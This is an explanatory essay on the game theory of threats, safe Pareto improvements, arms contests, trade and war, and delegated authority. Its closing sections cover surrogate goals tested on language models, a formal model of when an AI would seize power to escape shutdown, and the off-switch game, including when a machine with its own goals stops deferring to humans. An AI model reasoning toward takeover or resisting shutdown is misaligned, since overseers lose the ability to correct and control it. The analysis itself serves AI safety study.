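Even rare threats could do great harm if people carried them out. Some moral views give suffering much more weight than happiness, and some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them. Suppose a unit of resources spent on harm did 100 times as much bad as a unit spent well did good. Then carrying out threats with 1% of resources would outweigh all the good done with the other 99%. People with good values might also lose most of their resources without anyone carrying out a threat, because they would be less willing to make threats themselves.

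A law against extortion is the obvious answer to threats, and it is part of the case for shared rules. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all parties would agree to such a law or that it would last. They also say they haven't studied threats closely and that little has been written publicly about them, partly because discussing threats could encourage people to make them.

A potential victim could instead commit never to give in. If everyone believed this, nobody would gain by threatening them. But a threatener who doubted the commitment, or who had already made a binding threat, would carry out the threat, and both sides would lose.

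### Making failure less costly

Some researchers have looked for ways to reduce the damage from failed bargaining without first settling who should get what. One way is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it.

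Each country leaves the decision to an expert representative, who can demand the desert or hold back. By default, both countries raise armies, because a country without one could be invaded. If both representatives demand the desert, the countries go to war. Nobody knows how likely war is, so the countries can't easily agree on a fixed split that both would prefer to leaving the decision to their representatives.

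They can instead tell their representatives not to raise armies, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were still as bad as war. The representatives then face a choice with exactly the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands. The countries' own payoffs change in only one case:

| | With armies | With the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3 each | 1 each |
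| **One demands** | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| **Neither demands** | 1 each | 1 each |

The argument works only if the representatives ignore any option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its instructions depend on the other's. Otherwise, one country could send an army against an unarmed opponent.

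A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob tells his AI agent to mind Alice burning $100 as much as it minds the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bob loses nothing if she carries out the threat.

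They tested this on language models in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly harmless one. The model was meant to respond to both in the same way. The two best methods worked much better than simply explaining this goal to the model. One trained the model further on examples. The other split the task into three steps, in which the model identified a harmless threat, translated it into the ordinary one and then responded to the translation without seeing the original.

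The last step matters because a model may be less likely to give in to a threat it identifies as harmless. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on other tasks. All the extra training used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, so newer models may behave differently.

Surrogate goals work only if Alice believes Bob's agent really has them. If the agent minds both threats equally, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could make the agent slightly less likely to give in to the adverts, but that could change how it bargains with someone who ignores the surrogate goal.

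People can't easily prove what their representatives care about, and proving what they themselves care about is even harder. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore look for promises that others can check by watching what happens. The parties first sign a contract specifying the outcome of each combination of choices. They then write their choices on paper and reveal them at the same time.

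Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let such contracts include payments. Their example is a version of Chicken, a game in which each player dares or swerves and disaster follows if both dare. One player can also concede, which is always worse for that player than swerving but produces a larger total. A contract can use this option to move every payoff halfway to 5:

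| Written choices | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9 each | −2 each |
| **One dares** | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| **Neither dares** | 3 each | 4 each |

If only the first player writes "dare", for example, the second concedes. They get 8 and 0, and the first then gives the second 3. Because the contract changes every payoff by the same formula, it gives neither player a new reason to dare or swerve. This is also why a clash still has to hurt the players, since both would dare if the contract made daring harmless.

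An outsider can help when the players have no spare option such as conceding. The players agree that if both write "dare", they will choose an outcome worth 6 in total and pay the outsider 24, so each still ends up with −9. The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance. If each player writes "dare" one time in six, both do so one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a unit. The players split that sum whatever happens. Nothing is wasted when they clash, because the outsider gains what they lose.

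### What safe improvements leave open

Making conflict less harmful can encourage tougher demands. In the desert example, if Alice knew that a clash was really worth 1 to Aliceland rather than −3, demanding would always be her best choice. If Bobbesia then refused to follow the new instructions, the tougher demand could lead to a real war. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests that an agent's demands should be the same whether or not the other side takes part. Even this might be too weak, because an agent could demand 60% from everyone if it expects most others to take part, although it would have demanded only 50% from a particular opponent it knew wouldn't.

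*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that bargain as usual and, if the result is wasteful, renegotiate to replace it with one that is better for both. For instance, two AI systems whose talks fail could honour the result of a simulated war. Like Powell's lottery, this works only if the loser can't start a real war afterwards. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part, and under which none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded. But the agents must commit at the same time and be able to check how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances.

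The parties may also prefer different safe improvements, which is a milder form of the selection problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common and more valuable, but tended to make choosing between them harder, since payments can shift the gains from one player to the other. If the players can't agree on an improvement, they can still play the original game, so they are no worse off.

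Timing may be the hardest part. A surrogate goal may work only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments, because an agent that will be harmed by a clash has a reason to keep its demands moderate. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that a rule against an AI system changing its values without human approval would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human can be reached. Because the rule has an obvious safety purpose, the Center suggests a narrow exception for surrogate goals in that case.

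## When trade reduces fighting over resources and when it does not

Two sides that avoid a war may still spend heavily preparing for one. Fearon's model takes each side's chance of winning as given, but a side can raise its chance by buying weapons. Economists study this with models in which nobody's property is secure, so each party must decide how much effort to put into producing things and how much into seizing or defending them.

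### What it costs to be ready to fight

A contest success function gives each side's chance of winning for any combination of arms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe the most common version:

p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ).

Here G₁ and G₂ are what the two sides spend on arms, and m measures how much an advantage in arms matters. When m is 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending.

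Suppose the prize is worth 100 and m is 1. The first side can expect 100 × G₁/(G₁ + G₂) from the contest, minus the G₁ it spent. It gains by buying more arms until another unit of spending adds only one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when

100 × G₂/(G₁ + G₂)² = 1.

If both sides spend the same amount, G, this becomes 100/(4G) = 1, so each spends 25. Each has an even chance of winning, worth 50, and is left with 25 after subtracting what it spent on arms. Together they spend half the value of the prize. Both would be better off if neither had arms, but if only one side had none, the other could win everything by spending almost nothing. They waste less when arms matter less. For example, if m is one half, each side spends 12.5.

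Settling peacefully doesn't necessarily reduce spending on arms. Suppose the two sides arm first and then divide the prize in proportion to their arms. An extra unit of spending now buys a larger share of the prize instead of a better chance of winning all of it, but the gain is worth the same, so each side still spends 25. They avoid only the damage a war would have done.

How much they arm depends on how they expect to divide the prize. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, compares several rules. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, his model gives these results:

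| | Each side spends on arms | Each side ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| **War** | 20 | 20 |
| **Division in proportion to arms** | 25 | 25 |
| **Nash bargaining solution** | 20 | 30 |
| **Equal division, whatever the arms** | 0 | 50 |

The Nash solution gives each side what it could expect from war, plus half of the 20 that peace saves. Arms affect only the first part, so they are worth less than they would be if everything were divided in proportion to arms. Skaperdas, Nejat Anbarci and Constantinos Syropoulos had earlier found that rules giving more weight to what each side could get by fighting lead to more arming and leave both sides poorer. A norm against threats in negotiations can therefore benefit both sides without changing which of them is stronger.

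But a norm can't easily bring arming down to zero. If one side trusted in equal division and bought no weapons, the other could buy a few, almost certainly win a war, and keep 80 instead of 50. Garfinkel and Skaperdas expect diplomacy and institutions to replace much of the arming between rivals, but think some weapons will always remain as a last resort.

### Why the more productive side can end up with less

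Arms also take labour and materials away from production. Suppose two parties each have 100 hours, and the first can produce 4 units of goods an hour while the second can produce 1. They will fight over everything they produce, and m is still 1. If their property were secure, the first would make and keep 400 units and the second 100.

In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, the more productive party spends about 42 hours on arms and the less productive one about 83. Together they produce only 250 units. The less productive party has twice as many arms, so it can expect two thirds of the output, or 167 units, which is more than it could have made in peace. The more productive party can expect 83 units instead of 400.

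The more productive party gives up 4 units of goods for each hour it spends on arms, while the other gives up only 1, so the less productive party has a comparative advantage in fighting and specialises in it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that for much of history the richest people were kings, lords and knights, who owed their wealth to force.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer found a related result, which he called the paradox of power. If two parties are equally productive but one has 120 hours and the other 80, both spend 50 hours on arms and can expect equal shares of what they jointly produce. The poorer party matches the richer one by spending a larger share of its time on arms. But if the richer party has more than three times as many hours, the poorer one can expect a smaller share even if it spends all its time on arms. The result also assumes that neither side minds risk and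 that their contributions to production add up.

### When a longer future makes war more attractive

War can look better than a heavily armed peace if winning removes the need to arm again. Suppose two sides compete for a prize of 100 in each of two periods, and weapons last only one period. A war in the first period would destroy a tenth of each prize. The winner would take the rest and, with no opponent left, would not need to arm in the second period.

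Once both sides have bought their first weapons, each can expect 90 from a war, half of the remaining 180. If they settle, each gets 50 in each period but, under the Nash solution, has to spend 22.5 of the second 50 on new arms. Settling is worth 77.5 to each side, so both prefer war. If they cared only a fifth as much about the second period as about the first, war would be worth 54 and settling 55.5, so they would settle.

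With no last period, the condition for war in Skaperdas's model comes to

δ > 2(1 − φ)/(2 − φ),

where φ is the fraction of the resource that would survive a war and δ is what one unit in the next period is worth today. Even a war that permanently destroyed half the resource would be worth fighting if δ were above two thirds. This differs from the power shifts that Fearon and Powell studied, because neither side is growing stronger for some outside reason. The war itself creates the shift.

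A longer future helped Rose and Bill cooperate because a cheat would have to face the victim again, but here the winner never has to face the loser. Skaperdas also doubts that enemies have the trust that repeated cooperation requires. Salib and Goldstein reached a more hopeful conclusion about trade with AI systems partly because they gave a surprise attack a fixed value of 5,000. If victory brought lasting control of production, its value would also grow as the future got longer.

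Whether war is better than settling depends largely on how complete the victory is. In the two-period example, settling would be better if the winner still had to spend more than 25 on arms in the second period, perhaps to hold down the loser or face new rivals.

The basic prediction is supported by a laboratory experiment in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014), in which people were more likely to choose destructive conflict as the future became more important. This fits Tingley's results, although in his game the experimenter set the change in strength. Real wars seldom give the winner such a secure advantage, and they may become more destructive as both sides buy more weapons. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on an earlier version of the experiment, argues that cooperation is more likely if the damage depends on how heavily the sides have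 armed.

### What trade adds

Trade gives both sides something to lose by fighting, an idea that scholars of international relations call the liberal peace. In the two-period example, if peace also allowed trade worth 7 to each side in each period, settling would be worth 91.5, while war would still be worth 90. But trade can also make a disputed resource more valuable and help pay for weapons, so its overall effect depends on what the parties trade and with whom.

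In an example using Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, two countries dispute 100 units of oil. Each has 100 units of labour, which it can use to make arms or combine with oil to make goods. Its output of goods is the square root of the product of its oil and its remaining labour. If neither country can trade abroad, each puts 33 units of labour into arms and produces about 58 units of goods. A unit of oil is then worth 1.33 units of labour.

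If both can trade at world prices, the result depends on the price of oil:

| Price of oil, in labour | Each side's labour spent on arms | Each side ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| **No foreign trade (1.33 at home)** | 33 | 58 |
| **World price of 0.5** | 12.5 | 80 |
| **World price of 2** | 50 | 53 |

Countries have less reason to fight over oil when they can buy it cheaply abroad. When oil is expensive there, each country arms more heavily to get oil it can export. Unless the price is very high, the extra arms cost more than the trade brings in. The same reasoning applies to groups within a country, and may help explain why many countries rich in oil or minerals have grown slowly.

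The risk of theft can also stop trade altogether. Suppose two people can exchange goods that either might steal from the other, or make a good that nobody can steal but that is worth only 60% as much. If they trade, each spends half her resources on arms and ends up with 50 out of a possible 100. Making the safe good leaves each with 60, so they don't trade.

Whether trade reduces fighting also depends on whether rivals trade with each other or with other countries. *Interstate Conflict and International Trade* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) explains this through prices. If a country seizes land from a rival that supplies its imports, the rival has less to sell and those imports become more expensive, which makes conquest less attractive. If both rivals sell the same product to a third country, taking the other's land reduces competition and raises the price the conqueror receives, so each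 has a further reason to arm.

Military spending seems to follow this pattern. *Arming in the Global Economy* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov, 2019) uses data from the years around the end of the Cold War and finds that countries tended to spend more on their armed forces when trade with their rivals was more costly, and less when trade with their friends was more costly.

Trade also makes both partners richer, so they can spend more on weapons. Smaller countries usually gain more from trade in proportion to their size. If they put more of that gain into weapons, a larger partner can lose more from its shrinking military lead than it gains from trade. *Microchips and sneakers* reports evidence that trade does less to keep the peace as the weaker state gets better at exploiting its gains.

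Dependence on imports can provoke an attack. Garfinkel and Syropoulos describe a model by Roberto Bonfatti and Kevin O'Rourke in which a rising country expects to need more and more imports that its rival could blockade, so it may attack before it becomes more vulnerable. Bonfatti and O'Rourke see something like this in Japan's attempts to secure its own raw materials before the Second World War.

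*Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) combines many of these effects in a model where two countries dispute a resource, decide how much to arm and then either fight or settle. War ends all trade between them. If war is destructive enough, peace is stable even when trade offers almost no gains, and large gains can lead both sides to disarm completely. If war is only moderately destructive, peace may depend on trade. It is then stable between any two countries whose products differ enough.

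When two countries' products are more alike, peace can be less stable between equals than between a large country and a small one. Equals have the most to gain from trade, but they also arm most heavily against each other, so each would save the most by eliminating the other. A small country can't afford enough arms to make attacking a large one worthwhile, and the large one doesn't have to spend much to stay ahead.

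The model treats each country as a single decision-maker, but trade has similarly mixed effects on disputes within a country. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015), in *Trade openness and the settlement of domestic disputes*, find that opening a country to trade can either help rival groups settle or push them into open conflict. The groups are most likely to settle when the ordinary gains from trade are largest.

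### What the record of trade and war shows

The effect of trade on war is hard to measure because countries that expect to stay at peace also trade more. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that countries that depended more on each other's trade were less likely to fight, while Katherine Barbieri found no significant relationship. Later, in 2008, Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found that trade between two countries made a dispute between them less likely to become a war, but that trade with the rest of the world made war between them more likely, because each then depended less on the other.

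*The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case that trade itself helps to keep the peace. It uses data on pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014. Air transport improved faster than shipping over this period, which increased trade between some pairs more than others for reasons that had little to do with their politics. More trade led to fewer and less intense conflicts. According to *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an article from the think tank CSIS, doubling the trade between two countries reduced their probability of military conflict by roughly 30%, so a probability of 1% a year would fall to about 0.7%.

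This method works only if better air transport affected conflict mainly through trade. Planes also carry tourists, migrants and soldiers, and it is hard to rule out all their effects on conflict. The 30% is also an average, so it doesn't show that trade in oil or advanced chips between two armed rivals would have the same effect. Before 1914, many people thought economic ties had made a great European war unthinkable. The evidence gives good reason to expect trade between two countries to reduce the risk of war between them, but not to rely on trade alone to prevent it.

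### A model in which humans and an AI are bound to fight

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would try to take power from the people who control it. The AI gets a reward of r in each period that it operates. Unless it takes over, there is a probability p in each period that humans will shut it down for good. A takeover costs it C, always succeeds and removes the risk of shutdown. If the AI values a reward in the next period at γ times the same reward now, cooperating and taking over are worth

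r / (1 − γ(1 − p)) and γr / (1 − γ) − C.

If r is 1, γ is 0.99 and p is 1%, cooperating is worth about 50 and taking over is worth 99 − C. The AI therefore attacks if C, its loss from taking over, is less than about 49 periods of reward. If γ is 0.9 and p is 10%, it attacks only if C is below about 3.7. As in Skaperdas's model, a more patient party has more reason to fight for a permanent advantage.

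Saklakov then lets humans choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down first:

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans trust** | High for both | Very low for humans, value of a takeover for AI |
| **Humans shut it down first** | Moderate for humans, 0 for AI | Low for both |

His main theorem is that stable peace is possible if the AI would lose something by attacking. Otherwise, one side or the other will start a conflict. He concludes that a capable AI with long-term goals will turn to confrontation unless strong alignment or outside controls prevent it.

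The theorem is right that mutual trust can't be an equilibrium if the AI would gain by attacking people who trust it. But the table doesn't establish that both sides will then fight, because most of its payoffs are words rather than numbers. If a losing fight is worse for the AI than being shut down, it won't resist humans who are about to act. Humans would rather trust an AI that doesn't fight, but if they trust it, it will attack. No pair of fixed choices is then stable, so each side would have to act unpredictably, and they would sometimes be at peace.

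The theorem also covers an AI that would neither gain nor lose by attacking. Peace is still a Nash equilibrium in that case, but Saklakov rules it out by assuming that humans won't trust an indifferent AI.

The assumption that a takeover always succeeds matters a great deal. In the example with γ at 0.99 and p at 1%, suppose a takeover carries a penalty of 1 and a failed attempt ends in shutdown. The AI then attempts a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 52%.

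Saklakov also leaves out bargaining and trade. If working with people doubled the AI's reward in each period, and a takeover would end that benefit, cooperating would be worth about 100.5, more than the AI could get from a takeover even if the takeover caused it no losses. However, he assumes that a successful takeover gives the AI only safety. If the AI also gained control of everything people own, it would have a stronger reason to attack than his formula implies.

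The biggest problem is that the AI faces the same risk of shutdown even when humans choose to trust it. If trust meant that they would never shut it down, p would be 0 and cooperating would be worth 100 in the example, against at most 99 for a takeover. Cooperating would then be better for any values of γ and C, so the conflict in this model comes entirely from the threat of shutdown. But people couldn't easily make a believable promise never to use an off-switch, and keeping it would mean giving up a way to stop an AI that had gone wrong.

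## Who decides when one party can overrule another

Parties who have stopped fighting over resources still have to decide how to use them. They could build a joint agent with agreed weights, as Alice and Bob did with their robot, but usually one of them has the last word. A contract can settle some decisions in advance, but nobody can foresee everything. For example, a printer's contract to supply a publisher with 10,000 books a month might not cover what happens if paper runs short or readers start to want a new format. The right to decide in such cases is called a residual decision right.

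In the 1980s the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart linked decision rights to ownership, and Hart later developed the idea with John Moore. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) summarizes the idea that owning an asset gives a person the right to decide how it is used.

Ownership matters because it affects what each party gets if talks fail. Suppose the printer could spend 30 to adapt a press to an unusual format and create 50 of extra value. The contract can't describe the work well enough to set a price, so he and the publisher will bargain once the press is ready. If the publisher owns the press, neither side gets any of the 50 without the other. Nash's solution gives each of them 25, and the printer won't spend 30 to get 25. If the printer owns the press, he could get 40 from other customers. He and the publisher split only the remaining 10, so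 he gets 45 and the investment is worth making.

Economists call the printer's problem hold-up, because one side can demand a share of the gains after the other has paid for them. Ownership protects only the owner, though. If the publisher also had to invest, she would face the same problem when the printer owned the press, so it makes sense to give ownership to the party whose investment matters more.

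### Formal and real authority

The right to decide is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to choose. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board and may themselves approve whatever their divisions propose.

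In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal (such as a chief executive) and an agent (such as a division manager) choose one project or none. The projects all look alike at first, and some are so bad that neither party would pick a project at random. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth b to him. The principal gets only αB from the agent's favourite, and the agent gets only βb from the principal's. The closer the fractions α and β are to 1, the more the two agree.

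Each party also decides how hard to investigate. Let P be the chance that the principal learns what every project is worth, and A the chance that the agent does. Raising either chance takes effort. Whoever lacks formal authority then recommends a project. If the party in charge has learned nothing, it accepts the recommendation, because even the other's favourite is better than no project. If it has learned what the projects are worth, it picks its own favourite. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the average payoffs are these:

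| | Principal has authority | Agent has authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal gets** | PB + (1 − P)AαB | AαB + (1 − A)PB |
| **Agent gets** | Pβb + (1 − P)Ab | Ab + (1 − A)Pβb |

Formal authority matters only when both parties are informed. If only the agent is informed, he gets his favourite project whoever is in charge, so he has real authority. If the amount each party investigates stays the same, handing over the decision therefore lowers the principal's expected payoff by PA(1 − α)B, where PA is the chance that both are informed and (1 − α)B is what she loses by not getting her favourite project.

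But how much each party investigates depends on who has authority. When the principal has it, what the agent learns helps him only if she has learned nothing, so being informed is worth (1 − P)b to him. When the agent has authority, being informed is worth (1 − βP)b to him, because he can then choose his own favourite even if she is informed too. If b is 30, β is one third and P is 45%, those values are 16.5 under her authority and 25.5 under his. A superior who can overrule a subordinate therefore tends to get less initiative from him, and he investigates less as she investigates more.

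### When giving up the right to decide pays

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, put numbers on this model. With no project, each party gets 10 points. Each gets 40 from its own favourite, and the agent gets 20 from the principal's. The principal gets 35 from the agent's favourite when their preferences are close and 20 when they are further apart. A 100% chance of being informed costs 25 points, and the cost rises with the square of the chance, so a 50% chance costs 6.25. If both parties care only about points, the model predicts these results:

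| | Principal's chance of being informed | Agent's chance of being informed | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Close preferences, principal decides** | 45% | 35% | 23.3 |
| **Close preferences, agent decides** | 25% | 55% | 25.6 |
| **Distant preferences, principal decides** | 55% | 25% | 20.1 |
| **Distant preferences, agent decides** | 25% | 55% | 17.3 |

When the principal and agent have similar preferences, she loses only 5 points by getting his favourite instead of her own. His extra effort and the effort she saves are worth more than that. When their preferences are further apart, she loses 20 points each time he chooses differently, and his extra effort doesn't make up for the loss.

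She could keep her authority and promise not to interfere, but the agent would have reason to doubt her. In the case where their preferences are close, an agent who was sure she wouldn't investigate would work harder and raise his chance of being informed to 60%. She would then get 25 points, more than the 23.3 she gets by investigating as much as she likes. But once he was working that hard, she would gain by investigating a little, and he would expect her to. Being visibly too busy to investigate can make her promise believable. Aghion and Tirole argue that the best organisations are in a sense always overloaded, because a manager with many subordinates can't look closely at what each of them does. Urgent deadlines and a reputation for stepping in only on important matters have a similar effect.

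Delegation can reduce the agent's effort if he already knows of a project that is good for him and bad for the principal, because with authority he could choose it without investigating anything. Aghion and Tirole suggest ruling out such projects in advance or letting the principal veto them.

An agent may also accept a job more readily, or for lower pay, if he can make the decisions that matter most to him, so a principal should hand over decisions that affect her little and the agent a lot, such as how he dresses. Aghion and Tirole note that companies often let divisions run their own manufacturing and purchasing but keep central control of advertising and union bargaining, which affect the whole firm. A principal who already knows a subject well should also keep authority over it, because she needs the agent's initiative less.

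Authority also affects what the agent is willing to share. Suppose he knows something that would make the principal's investigation easier. If he has authority, he gains by telling her, because she can then help when he finds nothing. If she has authority, he gains only if the fraction of his best result that he gets from her choice (β) is greater than his chance of being informed himself (A). For example, an agent with a β of 30% and an A of 50% does better to keep quiet.

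In an arrangement in between, an agent might be free to start a project without approval, while the principal can stop it later at some cost. The principal will then step in only when a lot is at stake, so the agent keeps more initiative than if he needed permission first. Aghion and Tirole compare this to a president whom a legislature can remove, but only through impeachment.

A principal can delegate a decision to a better-informed agent, or ask the agent for advice and decide herself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that she should delegate as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

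In a standard example, the best choice for the principal is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and her loss is the square of the distance between that number and the actual choice. The agent knows the number but wants a choice 10 higher. If she lets him decide, she always loses 100. If she asks him for the number and takes him at his word, he will add 10, and if she subtracts 10, he will add more. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the number is above or below 30. She then chooses 65 or 15, and loses about 308 on average. Delegation is better for her unless the agent wants a choice more than about 29 too high. Beyond that, she does better to ignore him and choose 50.

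Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. An agent who fears a veto has a reason to propose what the principal will accept, so his proposal reveals less of what he knows.

### Whether people value deciding for its own sake

In these models, people value authority only for the outcomes it brings. Fehr and colleagues tested this with a card game, played mostly by students in Zurich. A principal and an agent saw 36 cards on a screen. One card was face up and gave each of them 10 points. The other 35 included the best card for the principal, the best card for the agent and 33 cards worth nothing. The principal first chose whether to keep the right to pick a card or give it to the agent. Both then chose how likely they were to learn where every card was, and the player without the right to pick recommended a card to the other.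 Each person played ten rounds with changing partners.

In two of the game's four versions, principals could expect to earn more by delegating, but they did so only about 40% of the time. Given the effort they expected from agents, delegating would have earned them more in a clear majority of cases, so they weren't too pessimistic about the agents.

Fehr and colleagues think principals disliked being overruled. A principal who delegated earned the same from the agent's favourite card whether or not she knew where her own favourite was. But principals who knew, and then saw the agent choose another card, were significantly less likely to delegate in the next round. In a control version, principals always remained uninformed after delegating, so nobody could overrule them. They delegated significantly more often in this version, although they had less to gain from delegating.

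Authority also had a stronger effect on effort than the model predicts. People with the right to decide worked harder than would have earned them the most, and between 30% and 50% of those without it, depending on the version, made no effort, though a little was nearly always worthwhile. For instance, when the principal has a 45% chance of being informed, a 5% chance of being informed takes about 0.06 points from the agent and brings in about 0.8. Regret could explain both results. A subordinate who learns where the best card is but can't choose it may regret the effort, while someone in charge who learns nothing may regret wasting the right to choose.

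Delegation looks better in these results than in the model because it has a larger effect on the agent's effort. The results also help explain why people delegate too little. When the principal and agent have similar preferences, delegating raises the principal's expected payoff by 2.3 points, so a principal who would give up 3 points to stay in charge will not delegate.

People may keep control because they expect to earn more that way, so it is hard to measure directly how much they value control itself. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) introduced a method that separates the two motives. It finds the point at which a person is indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it, then asks her to value the same two gambles with no decision attached. If she values the gamble from delegating at 60 and the gamble from keeping control at 50, control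 itself is worth 10 to her. The large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond what the rights could earn them.

People might value control because they want power over others, independence from others, or self-reliance. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) reports experiments in France and Japan designed to tell these motives apart. Participants in both countries valued control, and self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect. If that holds more widely, people may resist handing decisions to a capable adviser even when nobody gains power over them.

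### The off-switch game

An off-switch gives a human a veto over a machine. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason to leave that veto in place. In Dessein's model the agent is better informed than the principal, but in this game the human knows more than the machine about the thing that matters most, her own preferences.

A machine is considering an action. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the machine off. Its only goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

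Suppose a machine is considering an act on behalf of a person who can switch it off. The act is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Going ahead without her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine defers to her and she knows which case it is, she allows the act only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The machine gains from the off-switch because her decision gives it information it lacks.

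Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that deferring is better than acting alone if the human never makes mistakes and the machine thinks the act could be either good or bad for her. But the gain shrinks as the machine becomes more confident, and disappears when it is completely certain. If it is 99% sure that the act is good, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9.

People do make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring in the original example is worth

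0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4, which is also the chance that the act is bad. In examples like this one, a machine that would otherwise go ahead should defer as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A machine that is 99% confident would act alone if the human's error rate were just over 1%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the child an off-switch, because the car can determine what it should do and the child can't.

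In their own model of human error, people make more mistakes when little is at stake. If the machine's beliefs about the value of the act follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

σ² × R − |μ| × C.

Here R is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the act as the act's value rises, and C is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because her choices depend on what is good for her. The second is what the machine's expected loss would be if she overruled it at random.

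A machine that is too uncertain isn't much use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, machines were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence they had. Extra uncertainty gave them more reason to defer but made them less helpful, especially when they had many possible actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the need for a fine balance between too much certainty and too little.

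The machine also has less reason to defer if it can learn what people want from something other than the human's decision. In the model, that decision is its only source of this information.

The assumption that matters most is that the machine has no goals of its own. Suppose instead that it gets a private benefit of k whenever the act goes ahead, and that the human never makes mistakes. Going ahead is now worth 2 + k to the machine. Deferring is worth 6 + 0.6k, because she allows the act only 60% of the time. The machine prefers to go ahead if

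2 + k > 6 + 0.6k,

which means k must be greater than 10. Above that level, it wants to carry out the act even when it knows the act would harm her, so her information is of no use to it. Uncertainty about what she wants can't solve this problem.

If the human sometimes makes mistakes, smaller private benefits can also stop the machine from deferring. It stops once k is above about 7 if the human's error rate is 10%, and once k is above about 4.5 if the rate is 20%. A machine with modest goals of its own might therefore accept correction from a careful supervisor but not from a careless one.

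### Machines that learn what people want

The original game leaves open how the machine forms its beliefs about the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a step in which the human first tells the machine about her preferences. In the paper's example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter. The machine uses her answers to estimate how much she would like any recipe and how uncertain that estimate is. It can then make a new recipe, keep the old one, or leave the decision to her.

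Their results agree with the original ones. If the person never makes mistakes, the machine never does worse by deferring. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a machine with no uncertainty should never defer, while an uncertain one should defer only if the benefit of what it learns from her outweighs the harm from her mistakes.

Asking can also lower the machine's payoff. If it lowers the payoff by 1 in the original example, the machine still defers, because deferring is worth 5 and acting alone is worth 2. If it lowers the payoff by more than 4, the machine acts alone. If asking lowers the payoff at all, a machine that has no uncertainty will never ask, even if the person is always right. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep an off-switch shouldn't penalise the machine for asking.

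They also show that the person has no reason to lie about her preferences, because the machine is trying to give her what she wants. This too would change if the machine had goals of its own, since she might then gain by exaggerating how much she disliked an act that benefited it.

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned what a person wanted from 30 imperfect comparisons. They tried four estimation methods. The machine never deferred to the person when it used a single best estimate with no measure of uncertainty. It sometimes deferred with the other three methods, and the results differed fairly little among them. Benavoli and colleagues interpret any failure to defer as disabling the off-switch. This is a strong reading, because a machine could act without asking and still let people stop it later.

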